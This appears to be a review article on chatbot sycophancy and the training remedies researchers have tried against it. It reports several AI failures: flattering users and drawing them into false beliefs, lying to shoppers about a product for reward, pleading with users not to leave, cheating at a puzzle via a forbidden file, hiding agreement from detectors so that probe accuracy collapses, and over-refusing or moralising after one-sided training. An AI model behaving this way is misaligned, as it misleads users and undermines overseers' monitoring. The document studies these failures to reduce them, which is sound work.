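Anthropic describes tests of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and of its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model performed similarly to its predecessors on prompts about usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. These tests measure safety broadly rather than flattery, but they also show that single-turn and multi-turn testing can give different results.

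Anthropic also uses automated audits, which can look for problems that a fixed list of questions doesn't cover. Its open-source tool Petri gives an auditor model a short instruction, such as to play a user who becomes steadily more convinced that the neighbours are spying. The auditor improvises the conversation and can invent the results of tools that the chatbot tries to use. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript. Developers can easily run the same instruction many times on an old and a new version, but the auditor and the judge can share the chatbot's blind spots.

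Automated scores also depend on which model grades the answers. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated an older sycophancy test on 400 questions and had two models grade the same answers. GPT-4o flagged 93 cases of sycophancy, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40. A developer who switches judges between releases could therefore report a large improvement even if the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed. The FIGS researchers want their benchmark kept out of training because a chatbot could learn to score better with the judge without becoming more honest.

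## Training changes that reduce drift

When tuning has made a chatbot more flattering, developers can change the labels people give, the reward calculated from them, the text the model learns from, or the model's internal activity. Researchers have tried all four, mostly against flattery. Some tested a remedy during preference training that encouraged the behavior it was meant to reduce. Others only made a finished chatbot less flattering, which doesn't show that the improvement would last through further training on users' clicks.

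The simplest remedy is to give the approval signal less weight, but this has limits. In Meta's heart experiment, most of the extra goodbyes appeared even at the lighter weight.

### Who rates, and when

A developer can replace users' ratings with ratings from people who did not write the prompt. Shapira and colleagues expect this to reduce flattery but did not test it. Researchers could test it by asking prompt writers and strangers to judge the same pairs of replies, then training one chatbot on each group's choices. Independent raters would still have to judge advice before anyone knew how it turned out.

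Liang and colleagues address that problem with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows raters the outcome before they judge. In their shopping task, the simulated customer learns whether the product met the stated requirement before choosing which of two conversations gave better service.

Once the customer learns that the television has no 8K screen, lying about it no longer earns the assistant a higher reward. Developers can simulate the outcome instead of waiting for it, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about the product. A poor simulator will make mistakes, but the assistant can't earn a higher reward by influencing those mistakes.

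In the human test, 200 people shopped with an assistant trained in one of the two ways. The real result is again scored from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after choosing (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Both assistants learned from customer satisfaction, so comparing them directly tests the remedy against approval tuning, although a language model supplied the training feedback. Hindsight barely lowered immediate ratings and greatly reduced regret. It also improved actual outcomes in simulations of restaurant and course advice.

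The benefit of training with hindsight barely extended to flattery in general. On TrustLLM, a broad test of trustworthiness, the sycophancy rate was 68.5% for the original model, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training with hindsight.

Simulating whether a bakery will survive its first year is much harder than simulating whether a television has an 8K screen. Hindsight also fails when a bad outcome does not change the user's mind. Claude users who had acted on a false belief still rated the conversations above average.

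Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose training models on real outcomes. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" may earn a good rating every night, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship. Follow-up questions days or weeks later could help determine whether the user regretted the advice.

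Such follow-ups would be slow and expensive, so Anderson and colleagues suggest two substitutes. A developer could reward features that psychologists link to later wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Or a second model could learn to predict a conversation's outcome from its first part. Checking that either method works would eventually require real outcome data. Anderson and colleagues did not train a model this way, and they acknowledge that follow-ups could be biased, sparse and intrusive.

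### The smallest penalty for agreement

A developer who can't get better labels can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing such agreement.

In their covariance rule, agreement rises when M₁, the average of e^(βr) among agreeing replies, is larger than M₀, the average among the rest. A penalty of λ lowers the score of every agreeing reply by λ, which multiplies M₁ by e^(−βλ). Agreement therefore stays at its original level when

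M₁ × e^(−βλ) = M₀, which gives λ = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀)

If M₁ is no larger than M₀, tuning would not increase agreement anyway, and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, agreeing replies score 1.0, corrections score 0.5 and β is 2, so the penalty is ½ × ln(e² / e¹) = 0.5. Subtracting it from the score of agreeing replies leaves both kinds of reply at 0.5, so the share of agreeing replies stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%.

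When scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on β as well as the gap between the averages. In the example with a few excellent corrections, agreeing replies scored 0.7 points higher on average. At β = 0.5, a penalty of 0.40 is enough. At β = 2, no penalty is needed because the excellent corrections already reduce agreement.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty prevents a rise in agreement while changing the result of ordinary tuning as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. It lowers the reward for every agreeing reply by the same amount, so the original reward still ranks corrections by clarity and tact.

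The penalty only keeps agreement where it was before tuning. If training on example replies has already made the model flattering, as Yang and colleagues found for advice, it will stay flattering. A larger penalty could reduce agreement further. In the first example, a penalty of 1.0 would cut it from 30% to about 14%.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty holds average agreement steady, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with either kind of penalty.

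### Detectors that training can fool

The formula assumes that the developer can reliably detect agreement with a false belief. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar penalty with an imperfect detector. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic replies from a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, scaling the score to vary about three-quarters as much as the reward.

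Papadatos and Freedman asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked or really disliked the poem. With the ordinary reward model, best-of-N made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion as N increased. With the penalty, the feedback depended less on that opinion. The ordinary reward model had learned from human and synthetic preferences, so the experiment compared the penalty with preference-based selection. However, best-of-N does not change the chatbot, and the study did not measure how the penalty affected other qualities of the feedback.

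Training the chatbot against a detector is riskier, because it can make the detector's errors more common. Suppose 20% of replies agree bluntly and another 10% agree through hints that the detector misses. As before, agreement scores 1.0, correction scores 0.5, β is 2 and the penalty is 0.5. After tuning, blunt agreement falls to 17% but hinted agreement rises to 23%. The detector's results show an improvement, even though total agreement has risen from 30% to 40%.

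Training can also damage the detector. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the interpretability company Goodfire in which a model could cheat at a number puzzle by opening a forbidden file. A penalty based on a probe of the model's internal activity nearly eliminated the cheating. But when training could directly alter the activity that the probe read, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing.

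Accuracy stayed between 87% and 90% when the researchers used the probe's score only to decide which attempts to reinforce. In both cases, a newly trained probe still recognised cheating at least 97% of the time. A developer who penalises flattery this way should therefore retrain the probe before using it to check the result.

### OpenAI's penalty in GPT-5

OpenAI also used training to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, and its *GPT-5 System Card* lists the reduction among the model's main improvements. According to an OpenAI passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, the company graded replies for sycophancy in conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the grades as a training reward. This went further than OpenAI's first attempt to reduce sycophancy in GPT-4o, which was a change to the system prompt.

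Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a listing of benchmark results, reports that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The figures are from preliminary live tests, so they cover more ordinary conversations than a quiz does. But the listing gives no starting rate, and GPT-5 was a new model, so the penalty may not explain the whole fall. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and measurement, some flattery may also have become harder for the grader to detect.

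The problem persists in GPT-5's successors. GPT-6 Astra still failed some of the difficult FIGS conversations, though that test doesn't show how much it improved on GPT-5.

### Teaching by example

An older approach is to train a model on examples in which the correct answer does not depend on the user's opinion. Wei and colleagues tried this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). According to Papadatos and Freedman, sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on survey questions about language research, the subject of the training examples, but did not fall on questions about politics or philosophy. The study applied the method to existing models and did not test whether the reduction would last through later tuning on user approval.

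Anthropic has tried to get broader effects by teaching models the reasons for good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

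This suggests that a model can learn more from principles than from practice on the test, but the experiment did not test flattery separately. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So a model that has learned principles from ethical dilemmas may still flatter a lonely user late in a long conversation.

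AI systems can now search for such remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work on ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, the agents worked on failures where they could measure their progress. Relying on such measurements is a serious limitation for flattery, because the scores can mislead. The safety data that Williams and colleagues added improved standard sycophancy scores but did not eliminate the harmful behaviour.

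### Flattery from data that look neutral

Removing flattering examples won't help if the training data contain almost none. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. After DPO, the rate at which the model gave up correct answers under pushback rose from 12% to 32%.

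The training pairs contained slightly less agreement in the preferred replies (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one reply endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred reply just 10.6% of the time. The covariance rule predicts less agreement on those prompts, but it treats each prompt separately. In a real model, training on one kind of prompt can also change behavior on another.

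The habits seem to have come from the models that wrote the replies. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred reply and a tiny one the rejected reply. The large model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on the differences between their replies apparently made OLMo behave more like the large model, even in ways the replies did not show.

Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the preference labels. The trained model gave in 35% of the time when the large model's replies were labeled as preferred, and 0.6% of the time when the small model's were. Across 15 pairs of models that wrote the replies, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

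Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples did not help, and a random 75,000 examples were enough to produce the full increase in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing preferred and rejected replies from models that are about equally sycophantic. A developer can have a judge select both replies from a large pool of models. OLMo pairs selected this way increased sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did.

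This experiment involved no user approval, so it shows that a developer who stops using clicks can still train a more flattering model. But the size of the effect depends on the test. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's score on their own pushback questions rose by only 3.3 points after preference training.

### Steering during training

A persona vector is a steering vector, like the one Kirk and colleagues used, for a character trait such as sycophancy. To find the vector for sycophancy, researchers average a model's activity during sycophantic replies and subtract its average activity during other replies. Subtracting this vector from the model's activity should make the model less sycophantic.

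In preventative steering, the developer adds the sycophancy vector during training and removes it before release. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training does not have to build as much of it into the model.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three open models by fine-tuning each on data meant to make it sycophantic. Without steering, the models' sycophancy scores rose to at least 89%. The strongest steering limited the score to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the other two models remained highly sycophantic, at 60% for Qwen2.5-7B and 76% for Qwen2.5-14B.

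The side effects were uneven. MMLU scores hardly changed. On one safety test, the share of attacks that got Llama to give harmful help rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. On another, Llama complied with fewer unsafe requests, but the larger Qwen model's compliance rate rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Fel and colleagues tried a more selective method on the OLMo problem that Blank and colleagues had described. During DPO, they penalised the model when its preference for one reply over another depended on activity along the sycophancy direction. The model could still represent sycophancy, but the penalty discouraged it from using that representation to choose between replies.

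The penalty kept sycophancy close to its pre-DPO level while preserving nearly all of the improvement on six benchmarks. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering gave moderate results. Filtering the data and penalising individual replies did little better than training more gently, because they reduced sycophancy only by giving up some of the other improvement. The original probe became slightly less reliable, but a retrained probe still detected sycophancy perfectly.

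This is stronger evidence than making a finished model less sycophantic, because the remedy worked while preference training was pushing the model toward sycophancy. However, the preferences came from AI-generated pairs, not from users. The researchers also measured only whether the model gave up correct multiple-choice answers, so the result provides little evidence about praise or comfort.

Developers can instead subtract a vector each time a trained model writes a reply. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports less sycophancy in all 30 combinations it tested. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, so developers don't have to build one for sycophancy. But *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no suitable vector in either of its models,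 and Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier experiment in which adding a sycophancy vector unexpectedly reduced sycophancy, as subtracting it did.

### How a truthful flatterer can mislead

Training a chatbot to state only facts does not stop it from choosing the facts that a user wants to hear. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show how this could draw even a perfectly logical user into a false belief. In their model, the user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. Each round of conversation has four steps:

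1. The user states one of the two claims, choosing the false one with a probability equal to their current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a truthful flatterer picks one that supports what the user just said, if there is one.
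4. The user updates their confidence by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

Suppose the user states the false claim. The flatterer can support it unless both facts favour the truth, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The user hears evidence for the false claim 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. Each such fact multiplies the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds passes 99% confidence in it once supporting facts outnumber opposing ones by 12.

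If the chatbot always flatters, the tipping point is about 71% confidence in the false claim. Above that, the user on average hears more evidence for the claim than against it, becomes more confident, and states it more often. The same process can strengthen a true belief, so flattery polarises users, moving some toward the false claim and others toward the true one.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery. When the chatbot could invent facts and always flattered, half of the simulated users at some point became at least 99% confident in a false claim. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced this risk, but the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot, even when the chatbot chose its reply to please the user only one time in ten.

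The researchers then simulated users who knew the chatbot might be flattering them and tried to estimate how often it did. This awareness also reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. These users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that flattered them with selected true facts than to one that invented facts, probably because the first kind of flattery is harder to detect.

The users were simulated and had no source of information besides the chatbot. People who also consult other sources would get evidence that the chatbot had not selected. Still, the mechanism fits the trials by Rathje and colleagues, in which one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme. The agreement penalty also has a gap, because a detector that looks for endorsements of a false belief may not flag a true statement that encourages it.

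### When correction goes too far

The test that Blank and colleagues used counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. Their model that gave in 0.6% of the time may have been better at judging objections, or it may have ignored them. To tell which, a tester would need questions that the model first gets wrong and the user gets right.

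Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, designed a reward to discourage both faults. It has separate terms for resisting pressure, using the evidence provided, keeping a consistent position, avoiding agreement for its own sake and being factually correct. Across five models, training with this reward reduced sycophancy on every measure the researchers used. It also cut the effect of a user's suggested answer by up to 17 points on an existing test, although the training had not included that kind of pressure. The researchers trained on this reward alone, so they did not test whether its benefits would survive if they also rewarded user approval.

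Telling a chatbot not to flatter is less dependable. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that such instructions gave moderate improvements in six models and could backfire. When they instead had the models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, sycophancy fell close to zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. This method prompts finished models, but developers could train models on the resulting answers.

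Chatbots can also lose warmth. When Pulipaka and colleagues told a chatbot to put accuracy first, it more often dismissed what users had shared about themselves. Isley and colleagues avoided a similar trade-off by having the chatbot settle its judgement before softening the wording.

The risk is greatest when a developer rewards only the absence of one fault. In an experiment on harmful requests, Fel and colleagues used a harm score as the only reward. Harmfulness on one test fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals. Training a chatbot only to lower a flattery score could cause a similar failure, where it criticises every plan users describe.

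Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose how much the chatbot challenges them. As a "concierge", it would carry out requests; as a "collaborator", it would think a problem through with the user; and as a "coach", it would challenge the user when it mattered. The chatbot would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule them. This might have helped the ChatGPT users who found GPT-5 cold, without bringing back GPT-4o's flattery for everyone. But the people most at risk from flattery may be the least likely to choose a coach, and the default setting would still influence everyone else.

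### Remedies for intimacy and provocation

There is little comparable evidence on companion apps, but OpenAI has tried to reduce emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of August 2025 with an update from that October, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards for recognising distress, responding with care and guiding people towards real-world support. The company also created a set of tests for emotional reliance. The overall figure does not show whether the chatbot became less likely to claim affection or discourage goodbyes.

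The formula for the agreement penalty would also work for intimacy-seeking, although Shapira and colleagues do not use it for that. In the earlier goodbye example, a plea to stay earned 0.3 more reward than a plain farewell, and tuning raised the rate of pleading from 5% to 51%. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for every plea would keep the rate at 5%. This requires detecting the pleas, and a detector might easily recognise "Please don't leave me" but miss "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

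Existing work on flattery may also reduce some provocation in private chats. OpenAI counts "fueling anger" as sycophancy, so a penalty that covers OpenAI's full definition should discourage a chatbot from egging on a user who is furious with a colleague for missing a deadline. A penalty based only on false beliefs would probably not, because the colleague may really have missed it.

Public bots need a different test, since none of these experiments included an audience whose likes rewarded hostility. A simple remedy to try first would be to choose the post without hostility when readers would welcome two posts about equally, a rule that worked when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets. A developer could apply it through best-of-N sampling, without retraining the bot, then compare the new version with the unchanged one on how hostile their posts are and what reactions they get.
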